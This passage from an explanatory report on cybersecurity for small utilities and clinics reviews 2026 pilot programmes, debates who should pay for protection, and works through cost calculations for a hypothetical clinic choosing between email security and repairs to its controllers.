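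| Project Watershed 250 | The White House and Texas, with 13 companies | Texas water utilities | Six-month pilot |
| Project Lifeline 250 | The White House and South Carolina, with technology companies | Rural hospitals in South Carolina | Six-month pilot |
| Community Cyber Resilience Foundation | Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute | Utilities with under $100 million in yearly revenue | $10 million for up to 500 utilities |

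The Water Watch Center pays security firms to watch for intruders and advise the water utilities it serves, which usually have no security experts (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*). By late November, more than 100 systems had contacted it (Teale, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*). That is a good start for three months, but it is only about one in 450 of the more than 45,000 American systems small enough to qualify.

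According to Sabin (2026), in *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems*, the White House had been preparing Project Watershed 250 for months and may extend it to other states. The project was therefore not simply a reaction to the attacks. In Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to Lead Project Watershed 250 Cybersecurity Pilot* (2026), the state promises assessments and hands-on help with repairs, the part small utilities most often lack. Six months is not long, though, for a state with more than 7,400 public water systems.

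The hospital pilot is closest to the invented clinic's situation. *National cyber director rolls out latest pilot in South Carolina* (Starks, 2026) compares it to the water programme, since both connect organisations with companies that provide free services. The pilot does not yet help clinics in other states, but according to *South Carolina's rural hospitals receive free cyber support under pilot program* (Muoio, 2026), its organisers will judge which tools would suit the whole country.

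The fourth programme has no government involvement and no time limit. Greig (2026), in *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity*, reports that the companies will install and configure Dragos's monitoring tools and train the staff. The budget covers 500 utilities at an average of $20,000 each. The companies estimate that 97% of utilities are small enough to apply, so only a small share of those eligible will get a place.

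Anthropic's Cyber Mission also includes a programme that sends models, engineers and threat research to defenders of industrial equipment. Its partners include CrowdStrike, Hitachi and PwC. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a description of such systems as "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix", which fits controllers that accept commands from anyone.

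Companies that give away their products may also be looking for future customers. Their help can still be useful, but a utility should ask what the tools will cost when a pilot ends. Noyes, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, complains more broadly that the Trump administration has been gutting the country's cyber defences at the same time.

### Who should pay

These programmes depend on generosity, which the founder of DEF CON Franklin doesn't think will be enough. He is seeking grants but says the federal government ultimately has to step in (Geller, 2026, *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*).

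The clinic's figures show why an owner may not pay for a repair even when it is worthwhile. Suppose only $800,000 of the $2 million loss from the controllers would fall on the clinic, and the rest on its patients. At a probability of 3%, the repair saves the clinic an expected $24,000 in the first year but costs $30,000. A manager who looks one year ahead will decline, although the repair prevents $60,000 of expected harm in all. A subsidy of a little over $6,000 would change the decision.

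CyberScoop's *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), a commentary by Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky, argues for more public money. About 80% of American water systems lack even basic protection. Some 45,000 of them serve 3,300 people or fewer, and many are too small for the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate. The commentary's five-part plan combines stronger defences at large utilities, hands-on help for small ones, and federal support for both. Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky call the current pilots well intentioned but think they don't address the underlying causes.

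In 2023 the EPA tried to impose requirements without funding by reinterpreting existing rules to cover cybersecurity. It withdrew after widespread opposition and legal challenges from the water sector. A bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar and Adam Schiff would combine requirements and funding, with standards that vary by tier and $600 million a year for water cybersecurity. Divided equally among about 50,000 systems, that is $12,000 each, which would pay for disconnecting controllers and setting up good logins and backups, but not for replacing much equipment. *States, feds scramble to prevent more water cyberattacks* (Teale, 2026) mentions other state and federal funding proposals, along with experts' warnings that the systems remain vulnerable.

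Duties on software makers would cost the public less. As an illustration, if a manufacturer spent $500,000 to stop a controller from working until its owner sets a password, and 1,000 sites used that controller, the improvement would cost $500 per site. No site could buy the same protection for that price on its own. The Five Eyes statement calls for products that are secure by design and by default, but it has no legal force. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, will require makers of most products containing software to sell them without known exploitable flaws and normally to supply security updates for at least five years.

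However, five years is short for equipment that lasts decades, and most of the law's duties won't apply to products on sale before then. They also won't cover a scheduling application whose author has stopped maintaining it. For the next ten years or more, much of the weak equipment in use will have no maker with a duty to fix it.

Shared services suit round-the-clock work, such as monitoring a network. Keeping one analyst on duty at all times takes about five full-time staff. At $100,000 a year each, a single village utility can't afford them, but 100 utilities could share the team for $5,000 a year each. Someone at each utility would still have to answer the phone and act, and the company providing the service would be a much more valuable target than any one utility because it would have access to all 100.

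It is probably most sensible for makers to pay for the safety of new products, small organisations to share the cost of monitoring, and governments to subsidise replacing old equipment whose failure would hurt the public. A government that subsidised new purchases without setting safety duties for makers would pay for the same repairs again.

### The case for basic measures first

Many security professionals would tell the clinic to ignore the forecasts and protect its email. Bruce Schneier's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* (Schneier on Security) says that security professionals have recommended everything on the Five Eyes list for years, if not decades, but that it is still excellent advice. If the advice is the same whether or not AI changes the threat, a small organisation gains little by studying it.

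The record of forecasts supports them. Saxe's examples of predicted surges in phishing and voice fraud are a reason to doubt any particular number, including the clinic's new probabilities, which are guesses of the same kind. Most attacks on small organisations still use stolen passwords and missing updates, and money spent on a threat that never appears can't be used to prevent these attacks.

The clinic can work out how confident it would need to be. Suppose it has $50,000, enough for either email or the other two full repairs.

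| Loss avoided per year | If the old guesses are right | If the new guesses are right |
|---|---|---|
| Email ($40,000) | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| Scheduling and controllers ($50,000) | $8,000 | $92,000 |

If q is the chance that the new guesses are right, the second choice is better when

8,000 + 84,000q > 50,000 + 10,000q

which requires q to be above about 57%. A clinic that gives the new guesses even odds should therefore protect its email first. So the advocates of basic measures are right about a good many clinics, even though the new guesses taken alone put email last.

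Their argument is weaker when "basic" means only the usual measures on the usual systems. The Five Eyes list also includes disconnecting equipment. After paying for email, the clinic has $10,000 left, and taking the controllers off the internet would use $2,000 of it. The email measure and the disconnection together avoid about $53,000 a year in losses under the old guesses and $100,000 under the new ones. In both cases, that is more than the scheduling and controller repairs avoid. The clinic can therefore choose these two measures without deciding which guesses to believe, provided it knows that the controllers are online.
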